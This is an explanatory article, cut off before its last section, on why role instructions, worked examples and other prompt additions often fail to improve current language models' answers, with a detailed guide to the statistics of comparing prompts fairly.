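# Why longer and more structured prompts can fail to improve language-model answers

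## What an elaborate prompt adds and why it was expected to help

A prompt is the text a person or program gives a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude) to get an answer. A plain prompt states only the task and any required answer format. Guides to using language models have long recommended adding a role for the model to play, advice to take its time, solved sample problems, and lists of rules. Prompt elaboration means any such text that someone adds to a plain prompt in the hope of a better answer.

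Much of the advice dates from 2020 to 2023 and was based on experiments with models from those years. The original case for elaborate prompts depended largely on gaps in those models' training, and developers have since changed how they train models.

### How a model gets from a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It estimates how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. To produce an answer, the software picks a probable token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model can build on its own output. In arithmetic, once the text contains "48 − 19 = 29", the model can use the 29 in its next step instead of having to reach the final figure all at once.

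A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given, including a question. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would follow the request on a random web page. Much of the skill of prompting such a model was in writing text whose most likely continuation was the answer.

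Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests after it has learned to predict text, removes most of that work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this to GPT-3. Contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs, a separate model learned to predict the rankings, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to score well with that model. Contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. Adding sample tasks and answers to GPT-3's prompt narrowed the gap, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT, which had no samples in its prompt, in 71% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes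 the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompt wording alone could hardly bring out.

Developers can also train a model to write a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before its final answer, without being asked. Such a model is called a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way to do this. The model under training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, coding or logic. Automatic checks scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was between the required markers. Training then made attempts that scored above the average of the 16 more likely, and the others less likely. A short template told the model to reason before answering, but nobody showed it how to reason or told it how long to continue. Its responses still grew longer,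 and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Developers can often adjust how much current models reason through an effort setting, which is separate from the prompt. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, states that reasoning is always on in several of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2. How much these models reason depends on the effort setting and the difficulty of the request.

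The developer of a product usually places standing instructions, known as the system prompt, before the user's message. A single line typed into a company's chatbot may therefore reach the model along with a role and a page of rules that the user didn't write.

### One problem under two prompts

Here is a short arithmetic problem as a plain prompt:

> A library cart holds 48 books. A librarian shelves 19 of them, then loads 3 boxes of 6 books each onto the cart. How many books does the cart hold now? Give the answer as a number.

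The answer is 47, because 48 − 19 is 29 and the boxes add 18. An elaborate prompt surrounds the same problem with all of the following.

| Part | Added text | What it was supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Role instruction | "You are an expert mathematician with twenty years of teaching experience." | Steer the model towards the kind of text that an expert would write |
| Effort instruction | "Take your time." | Stop the model from blurting out a number; make it work through the problem |
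| Worked example | "A baker has 30 rolls, sells 12 and bakes 2 trays of 8. 30 − 12 = 18. 2 × 8 = 16. 18 + 16 = 34. Answer: 34." | Show the task, the method and the form of the answer |
| Worked example | "A bus carries 25 people. 9 get off and 4 get on. 25 − 9 = 16. 16 + 4 = 20. Answer: 20." | Make clear which features of the first example are the pattern and which are accidents |
| Rules | "Read the problem twice. List every quantity. Do one operation at a time. Check your arithmetic." | Prevent the slips that a hurried person would make |

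The elaborate prompt is several times as long, but the added text only concerns how to answer and contains no facts about the cart. Such text could help GPT-3 in 2020, because the examples showed that the text was a series of solved problems and that a number came next. An instruction-tuned model can tell from the request alone that it should solve the problem and give a number, and a reasoning model will usually write out the subtraction and multiplication without being asked.

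### Where the advice came from

The habit of putting worked examples in prompts goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The paper reports the model's results on dozens of tasks with different numbers of examples in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt had only an instruction in ordinary language, a one-shot prompt added one example, and a few-shot prompt included as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's internal parameters stayed fixed, so any gain came from the prompt alone. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

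Examples were expected to help partly because an instruction alone can leave the task unclear. Brown and colleagues pointed to a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which leaves open what the table should include and how it should look. They also found that the advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompts often grew with model size, so it was reasonable to expect examples to matter more as models improved.

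Models did poorly with ordinary few-shot prompts on problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working between the question and the answer in each example, as in the baker and bus problems above. With eight such examples, the largest GPT models and the largest of Google's PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or prompts.

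The researchers then tested which part of the method mattered. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, which gave it extra tokens to compute with but no intermediate results to use. In another, it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Both variants did about as well as standard examples with no reasoning. The benefit came from writing meaningful steps before the answer, which fits the account of how a model continues its own output. But small models wrote fluent, illogical steps and did worse than with standard examples, and on the easiest one-step problems the gains were tiny or negative.

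In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed that the examples were not essential. They began the model's answer with the words "Let's think step by step", let the model write its reasoning, and then prompted it again for a final answer. With a version of InstructGPT, this raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

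The zero-shot prompt in this comparison ended with wording such as "The answer is", which led the model to give a number immediately, so the gain came from writing out steps first. Eight worked examples without reasoning raised MultiArith accuracy only to 33.8%, while eight with reasoning raised it to 93.0%, so most of that improvement also came from the steps. A model that writes out steps by default has much less to gain from being prompted to do so.

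The evidence for role instructions was weaker. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, had GPT-3.5 write a detailed expert identity for each request and then answer as that expert. When the request was to describe the structure of an atom, the identity was a full paragraph about a physicist specialised in atomic structure. GPT-4, acting as a model judge (a language model that scores the answers of another), compared 500 pairs of answers. It preferred the expert version in 48.5% of them and the ordinary version in 23%. But the judge gave an overall rating rather than checking answers against a key, and the expert answers were longer, at 138 words on average against 108. Xu and colleagues took the extra length as a possible sign of thoroughness. The comparison does not show whether the judge rewarded better content or greater length.

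Developers still adopted the idea. In earlier documentation, Anthropic called giving the model a role the most powerful way to use a system prompt and said this could significantly improve performance in work such as legal analysis. In its current guide, Anthropic claims only that a role focuses the model's behaviour and tone.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, had one language model write instructions and another use them to solve GSM8K problems. In each round, the first model received the 20 best instructions so far, with their scores, and wrote eight new ones. In the 107th round it wrote "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With that sentence at the start of its answer, Google's PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the test problems, compared with 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no instruction.

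The calming words were apparently unnecessary, because "Break this down." scored 79.9%. More importantly, this PaLM 2-L had no instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues ran the same search for text-bison, a related model that was instruction-tuned, and it solved 56.8% of the problems with no instruction and 68.5% with the best one found. The best instruction found for each model therefore raised the untuned model's score by 46 points and the tuned model's by 12. The two models may have differed in other ways, and the instructions were in different places in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Still, it is an early sign that a phrase's success can depend on the model it was discovered on.

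### Three ways an addition can fail

Some additions to a prompt make little or no difference to accuracy. Kojima and colleagues tested "Let's think step by step" on SingleEq, a set of simple arithmetic problems. The model scored 78.7% with and without the phrase when they used "The answer is" to extract the final answer. They had expected this because the problems did not need several steps. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports that expert roles raised accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by an average of only 1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

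Adding to a prompt can also make answers worse. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, adding "Let's think step by step" lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. In some failures, the model's reasoning led to several options and did not narrow them to one. Combining good instructions can also lower accuracy. On PaLM 2-L, Yang and colleagues measured 71.8% accuracy with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." A sentence that merged the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", scored 49.4%.

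The easiest failure to miss is when an elaborate prompt leaves answers as good as before but makes them more expensive to produce. The model has to process the added text with every request, and some additions also make its output longer. Anthropic's guide gives the example of Claude Opus 5, which checks its own work without being told to. Prompts written for earlier models often include instructions to verify the answer, and on Opus 5 these can cause excessive checking, which adds tokens and delay. The guide recommends deleting these instructions rather than rewording them. A test that recorded only accuracy could show no change, even though the user would wait longer and the developer would pay more.

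Developers' advice has begun to shift the same way. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* warns that telling a reasoning model to "think step by step" may not help and can sometimes hinder it, and recommends trying a prompt without examples first. For its later GPT-5.5, OpenAI suggests describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. Vendor advice is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but its reasoning is easy to follow. Worked examples showed GPT-3 what the task was, and "Let's think step by step" led a model to write out its reasoning when it would otherwise have answered at once. Models now learn much of both in training, so the case for adding anything to a prompt depends on what it gives the model that the model does not already have.

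## How to tell whether a change of prompt helped

Experimenters can test whether an addition to a prompt gives a model something it lacked by running the same tasks with and without it and comparing the scores. The difference is often only a point or two, and chance alone can change scores by that much. Experimenters can also produce an apparent gain by trying many prompts and reporting the best, or by using a scoring method that is sensitive to the form of an answer.

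### Sampling error

Suppose a model with a plain prompt answers 140 of 200 test questions correctly, a score of 70%. The 200 questions are a sample of all the similar questions someone could have asked, and a different 200 would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller gives the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024):

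standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.7 and n = 200, the standard error is 0.032, or 3.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.4 points, either way, so the model's accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anything from 64% to 76%. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The 0.3-point gap between the scores for "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." and "Break this down." is too small to show that either prompt works better.

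A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark of counting in images, ran every model three times under each condition before comparing results, and found that a gap between two single runs meant little unless it was at least about 1.9 points. The noise also depended heavily on the model. The spread between repeats was 0.19% for GPT-6 Astra in one condition and 2.47% for Kimi K3 in another.

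The simple formula can understate the uncertainty in a score. Some benchmarks ask many questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, one such reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual error bars are also too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

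*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. Data noise matters to someone choosing a prompt for future work, because they need to know the second.

### Comparing two prompts on the same questions

Suppose someone adds "Take your time" to the plain prompt, and the model gets 144 of the 200 questions right instead of 140. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the difference would have a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, so it would have to be at least about 9 points to be distinguishable from chance.

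A paired comparison, in which the model answers the same questions under both prompts, is more precise. The tester looks at what happened to each question:

| | Right with the addition | Wrong with the addition |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the plain prompt** | 132 | 8 |
| **Wrong with the plain prompt** | 12 | 48 |

On 180 questions the outcome was the same with both prompts, so those questions give no reason to prefer either one. Of the other 20, 12 improved and 8 got worse, for a net gain of 4 questions, or 2 percentage points. If the addition had no effect on accuracy, each of these 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact sign test calculates how often 20 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8, in either direction. This happens about half the time (p ≈ 0.50), so the result is ordinary for an addition that has no effect.

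The addition could still be useful. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −2.4 to +6.4 points, which leaves room for a worthwhile improvement or a modest loss. With 20 changes, the split would have to be at least 15 to 5, a net gain of 5 points, for p to fall below the customary 0.05.

Pairing helps because a question that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the other. Wang calculates that, without pairing, two models that score around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

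Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. If two prompts lead to different outcomes on 10% of questions, as in the example, a test needs about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points, and about 300 to detect a true gain of 5 points. Many people who compare prompts informally use a few dozen questions, which is enough to detect only very large effects.

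### Picking the best of many prompts

People who tune prompts usually test more than one alternative, and the highest score tends to be above that prompt's true accuracy, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on its own set of 200 questions. Each score then has a standard error of 3.2 points, and the errors are independent. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth, or about 76%, even though that prompt is no better than the other 19.

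Usually all the prompts are tested on the same questions, which shrinks the figure. If the 200 questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, so only the part of the error that differs between prompts affects which one wins. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) bases its model of prompt selection on this division into shared and separate error. By its formula, if each pair of prompts leads to different outcomes on 10% of questions, the separate error is only about 1.6 points, and the winner looks about 3 points better than it is. The shared error still affects the winner's score, but is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

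Hu and Tang also measured the problem in GEPA, a program that rewrites a prompt after studying its failures and returns the version with the best score on a validation set. They tested each returned version on 600 questions that had played no part in the search. With only 16 validation questions, the two measures of improvement were far apart:

| Task | Starting point | Gain on the 16 validation questions (points) | Gain on 600 fresh questions (points) |
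|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | Simple prompt | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' queries) | Simple prompt | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | Simple prompt | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC | Already optimised prompt | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77 | Already optimised prompt | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The search found a much better prompt for TREC when it started from a simple one. But the validation score alone was not enough to distinguish that success from the near-failure on Banking77. The score was most misleading when the starting prompt was already good.

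A fresh test set corrects for the winning prompt's luck on the questions used to select it, so its score on the new questions is right on average. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), Lumer, Sen and colleagues used GEPA to optimise the system prompts of a research agent built on GPT-5.4, scoring its cited reports from 0 to 1. The best of seven candidates improved the score by 0.202 on 24 validation tasks but by only 0.079 on 500 new tasks. The smaller gain was real, as 287 of the new tasks improved and 147 got worse. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorised answers to training questions. These answers gave no extra gain even on the questions they came from, so Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge.

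When there are too few questions for a separate test set, a tester can pick the best prompt on one half and score it on the other, then repeat this over many random splits. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) applies this method to the prompts that an optimiser had considered for detecting toxic text in several languages. One of the discarded prompts appeared to beat the one the optimiser chose by 0.021, but the advantage was −0.001 when prompts were picked and scored on separate halves.

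The fresh set must be large enough to give a precise estimate. Hu and Tang found that 64 new questions removed the average bias from the reported gains, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The set stays fresh only until someone uses its results to revise the prompt. The bias grows with the number of choices, so it is especially severe when someone picks the best role separately for each question after seeing which answers were right.

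### How much wording and format matter

A difference can pass all these checks and still have little to do with what the added words mean, because models can react to any change in a prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the separators, spacing, capital letters and option numbering in few-shot prompts. They tried ten of these layouts on each of 53 tasks, using models such as Meta's LLaMA-2. The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and in one case the gap was 76. Chance widens the gap between the best and worst of ten noisy scores, but it cannot produce 76 points. Layouts that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

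To score an answer, Sclar and colleagues usually checked which of the allowed options the model considered most probable. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this method and rigid text matching both exaggerate sensitivity, because they can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. They tested seven newer models with 12 differently worded templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation across templates of 28 points when they scored it by option probabilities. When a model judge read each written answer and compared it with the correct one, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. A judge was not essential. On the MATH benchmark, a careful program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results. (An answer-extraction error in GSM8K scoring, covered under worked examples,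 is a related problem.)

Hua and colleagues make a strong case that poor scoring caused much of the variation in the models they tested. They did not retest Sclar and colleagues' older models, which may have been as unstable as they looked. Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. When human annotators checked a sample, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates. Answers to the rest switched between right and wrong, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

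Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that some newer models still react to surface changes. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful kind of typo or spacing error lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5 by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 5.7 for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to minimal. These figures are probably too high, because each reports the worst of several variants measured in single runs, and picking the lowest of several noisy scores exaggerates the drop. Typos also damage the question itself, unlike adding a role or a piece of advice.

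Other recent results suggest that wording has a modest effect on average scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), Messing tried four wordings on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. *GraphInstruct* (2026), which tests whether models can build graphs to a specification, found that prompting strategy explained at most 2% of the variation in frontier models' performance and mattered more for weak models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models and larger models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt.

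Even Messing's narrow range is 1.4 points wide. If a new role instruction raises a score by one point, the tester still has to rule out that a harmless rewording would have done the same.

### Separating a role from a rewording

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, included a control for the effect of wording. They gave seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 162 personas in the form "You are a ...", covering occupations, nationalities, beliefs and other traits. They also tested the models with no persona and with 30 versions of "a helpful assistant", 29 of them paraphrases written by GPT-4. The 30 versions mean the same thing, so differences in their results show how much a model reacts to wording alone. If results vary no more across the personas than across these versions, there is no sign that the role itself matters.

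Scores varied more across the 162 personas than across the 30 paraphrases, for every model and dataset. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5's best and worst personas were 38.6 points apart. GPT-4's gap averaged 4.6 points over three knowledge benchmarks. Chance alone would put the highest and lowest of 162 scores about 30% further apart than those of 30, so comparing only the gaps is unfair. The paraphrases mostly scored close to the prompt with no persona, which is better evidence that the content of a role can change a model's answers.

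A persona can change a model's answers without improving them. On TruthfulQA, the lowest-scoring persona was a "person with fascism ideology". Across all of MMLU, the prompt with no persona ranked first. Luz de Araujo and Roth then looked at four subject areas where some personas were relevant experts. On psychology questions, the psychologist persona ranked first and the no-persona prompt ranked third. In law, computer science and health, the average expert ranked below the no-persona prompt. The best single expert beat that prompt in law and computer science, but this comparison is subject to the winner's curse because the best expert was picked after the test. In health, none of the 11 relevant personas beat the no-persona prompt.

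The same control can help test other additions to a prompt, such as "Take your time". One can compare that sentence with several neutral sentences of about the same length, and with several paraphrases of the advice. Luz de Araujo and Roth used only one wording for each persona in these accuracy tests, so a persona's score may partly reflect that wording.

### Scores near the maximum

A benchmark leaves little room to measure improvement if the model already answers nearly every question correctly with the plain prompt. At 95% accuracy on 200 questions, there are only 10 errors left to fix. If an addition to the prompt corrected 5 of them and caused no new ones, it would halve the error rate, but a two-sided exact sign test would give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

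This ceiling effect matters for GSM8K, the benchmark on which the best-known phrases became famous. Hu and Tang's task model already solved 95% of its problems, and GEPA's search produced no real gain. This result is little evidence of whether a better prompt would help the same model with harder mathematics. Similarly, a prompt that raised early models' scores on GSM8K may have no room to raise a current model's score.

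Romanou and colleagues found that on MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, more than half of the variation they measured came from surface changes to the prompt and less than half from differences in question difficulty. They interpret this as saturation, in which many models know about the same amount of the material and the remaining differences in score partly reflect how well each one handles untidy text. Testing a more elaborate prompt is more informative on tasks that the model gets wrong fairly often with a plain prompt.

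### Judges that reward length

For tasks with no answer key, testers often use a model judge to decide which of two answers is better. These judges tend to favour longer answers. More elaborate prompts often produce longer answers, which can win these comparisons even if their content is no better. The longer expert answers in *ExpertPrompting* may have benefited from this bias.

A tester can reduce a judge's bias toward longer answers by asking for the same length under both prompts, or by comparing only answers of similar length. Giving the judge a narrower task also helps. In Hua and colleagues' study, the judge was given the correct answer and decided only whether the response matched it, so a response was unlikely to gain credit for extra words.

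The choice of judge can matter far more than the wording of a prompt. Messing had three judges rate responses on a safety benchmark, and differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, against less than 0.5% for prompt wording. Using several judges averages out their individual quirks, but if all of them give longer answers higher ratings, the average rating will also be higher for longer answers.

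## Role instructions such as "You are an expert"

The elaborate prompt for the library-cart problem began by telling the model that it was an expert mathematician with twenty years of teaching experience. That sentence contains no mathematics, so it can help only by changing how the model uses what it learned in training. Questions with one right answer give the clearest test of this, because a program can check each answer against a key without relying on a model judge.

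### Factual questions with 162 roles

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The roles were 112 occupations, such as lawyer or software engineer, and 50 relationships, such as mother or friend. The 2024 version of the study covers nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

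Each role came in four wordings, two that assigned it to the model ("You are a lawyer") and two that assigned it to the model's audience ("You are talking to a lawyer"). Across the models, no role gave significantly higher accuracy than the question alone. Most roles made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy. Llama 3 70B lost accuracy with more of the roles than the smaller models did, while no role significantly changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B or 72B.

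Most of these roles were unrelated to any given question, whereas guides usually recommend a role that fits the subject. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared matching roles with unrelated ones. Accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher with a matching role than with an unrelated one, a statistically significant difference but only one extra correct answer in 250. This result does not show that a lawyer role beats no role on law questions.

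The results looked much better when the researchers chose the best role for each question after seeing the answers. But with 162 attempts per question, this would happen even if roles affected answers at random. If each role independently had a 2% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one, at least one of the 162 would succeed 96% of the time. To benefit from this, a user would have to know the right role in advance.

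Zheng and colleagues tried several ways to predict which role would work best for a question. One program identified the question's subject with 78% accuracy, then used the role that had worked best on other questions in that subject. Another learned to predict successful roles directly. Most of these methods did only slightly better than picking a role at random, and on Qwen2.5 72B they did worse. The researchers also checked whether roles did better when their names were common or similar in meaning to the question. The correlations were mostly weak and varied between models.

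### Expert roles and irrelevant details

Zheng and colleagues used a single benchmark and a fixed list of roles. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, and wrote some of the roles to fit individual questions. They first set out what a role should do if it works as people expect:

| Requirement | How they measured it | Value if the model meets it |
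|---|---|---|
| Expertise Advantage: an expert role should do no harm | Accuracy with the expert role minus accuracy with no role | Zero or higher |
| Robustness: irrelevant details should not matter | The lowest value of (accuracy with the role − accuracy with no role) among all the irrelevant roles | Zero |
| Fidelity: accuracy should follow the role's stated education, specialisation and closeness to the subject | Rank correlation between the expected and observed order of the roles, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | Above zero |

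The nine models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Some expert roles were the same for a whole task. A language model generated the others for each question, at three levels of specialisation. For a question about what elephants think of humans, the roles were an expert in biology, an expert in zoology and an expert in elephants.

Expert roles met the first requirement, that accuracy rise or not change significantly, in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of role. This mostly shows that expert roles usually don't reduce accuracy significantly. In the most favourable case, Llama 3.1 70B with roles of medium specialisation, accuracy rose significantly in 37% of tasks and fell significantly in none. With the most specialised roles, Gemma 2 27B did significantly worse in 22% of tasks and better in 11%.

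Some of the gains may have come from information about the task in the roles. In one task, the model must answer from a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. The sample role for that task described an expert in applying information from passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". A plain prompt could give the same instruction without mentioning an expert. Expert roles helped or made no difference on this task in every model, while in physics and engineering they did harm or made no difference. Across all tasks, each step up in specialisation was associated with a gain of 0.8 percentage points, and each step closer to the subject with a gain of 0.2 points.

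Irrelevant details had larger effects. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told the models that they had one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours. These details significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the detail, and the largest drop was almost 30 points. The measure records only the worst name or colour, so at a 5% significance threshold, testing six harmless colours could produce a false drop in up to about 14% of tasks. The lowest figure may therefore be mostly noise, but chance cannot explain 59% or a drop of almost 30 points.

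Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Adding rules to the prompt, including one that irrelevant attributes should not influence the answer, had mixed results. In models with at least 70 billion parameters, the rules reduced the effect of names and colours and preserved any benefit from expertise, but in smaller models they lowered accuracy.

On the third requirement, the largest Llama and Gemma models often followed the stated level of education, scoring lower when told to answer as an "uneducated" person than as a college-educated one. A model can easily give worse answers than it is capable of, but telling it that it is an expert cannot supply facts missing from its training.

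### A report of gains up to 44 points

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks with prompts that assigned an expert role and told the model to use that expertise to think step by step. They report gains of up to 44 percentage points compared with asking the same questions without a role.

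The largest gains probably depend on how the researchers extracted answers from the responses. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer options, Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 20.9% with no addition to the prompt, 23.2% with "Let's think step by step" and 67.3% with a role. Random guessing would score 20%. The same model solved 86.2% of GSM8K problems with no addition, so it is unlikely to have been guessing at algebra. Khan and colleagues' program looked for a phrase such as "The answer is" and otherwise took the first letter from A to E in the response, so a stray capital "A" early in the working could count as the answer. A role could raise the score without improving the algebra if it led the model to state its choice in a form the program recognised.

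Accuracy also fell sharply in some cases. Microsoft's Phi-4 14B dropped from 73.2% to 40.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, though the program may have misread answers there too. On GSM8K, where answers are numbers, GPT-4.1 scored 86.8% without a role and 85.8% with one.

The researchers tried all eight roles on GPT-4o mini and then used the most effective one for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so some of the reported gains come from roles selected using the test questions. GPT-4.1's score on AQuA-RAT rose from 80.3% to 82.7% with the role selected this way. When the model chose its own role from the task description, it scored 68.5%.

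### Does a role strengthen instruction-following at the expense of recall?

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, propose an explanation for these mixed results. They tested six open-weight models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three lengths of each role. The shortest mathematician role was "You are a mathematician." and the longest was a paragraph of about 150 tokens on rigour, double-checking and common mistakes. They also built PRISM, a method that trains a model to use role-like behaviour only on requests where it helps.

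On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest role and 66.3% with the longest. The full benchmark has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error is small. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended conversations that a model judge scored from 1 to 10, long expert roles improved scores in five of the eight categories. Scores rose by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but fell by 0.65 for coding. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, a long "safety monitor" role raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%.

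A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, while instruction tuning teaches it to follow a format, adopt a tone and refuse harmful requests. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role strengthens the behaviour learned in instruction tuning and that this interferes with recall of facts. This would explain why longer roles lowered MMLU accuracy more but also improved style and safety more. They also report that both the gains and the losses were larger in models trained more to follow system prompts.

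Hu and colleagues call this a possible explanation, and their experiments do not test it directly. They compared scores on different kinds of task but did not measure whether instruction-following and recall compete inside the model. They also had no control with neutral text of the same length, so the loss could come from adding any text. Their main results include two useful comparisons, an empty system prompt and the average of all 12 roles regardless of subject:

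| Model | MMLU accuracy with its default prompt (%) | Empty system prompt (%) | Average of 12 roles (%) | Matched expert role (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | no separate test | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

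Removing Llama's default system prompt alone lowered its score by 4.4 points. A role in the system prompt can replace that default text, so part of the drop that seems to come from the role may come from losing the default prompt.

Results by subject raise more doubts. The researchers had no matching expert for two of MMLU's four subject areas, social sciences and "other", so they used a description of a helpful assistant instead. Qwen's scores fell in those two areas but were unchanged in science and the humanities, where it had a real expert role. The separate comparison of role lengths shows losses in all four areas, so the two sets of results do not fully agree. With the same helpful-assistant role, Llama fell from 74.2% to 68.0% on "other" subjects but from 77.3% to 21.8% on social sciences. A model that had only lost access to its knowledge should still score about 25% by guessing among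 four options, so the 21.8% may reflect a preference for certain answer letters or a fault in the test.

The MMLU scoring compared the probabilities the models gave to the letters A to D, without having them write an answer. Hua and colleagues showed that this method can exaggerate the effect of a prompt. The MT-Bench results have a different weakness, which is that each category has only ten questions. In one of the paper's examples, a mathematician role led Mistral to miscount the outcomes of two dice, and its score on that question fell from 9 to 1.5. That change alone would lower a ten-question average by 0.75 points, more than the reported loss in coding.

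### Mixed results for reasoning-distilled models

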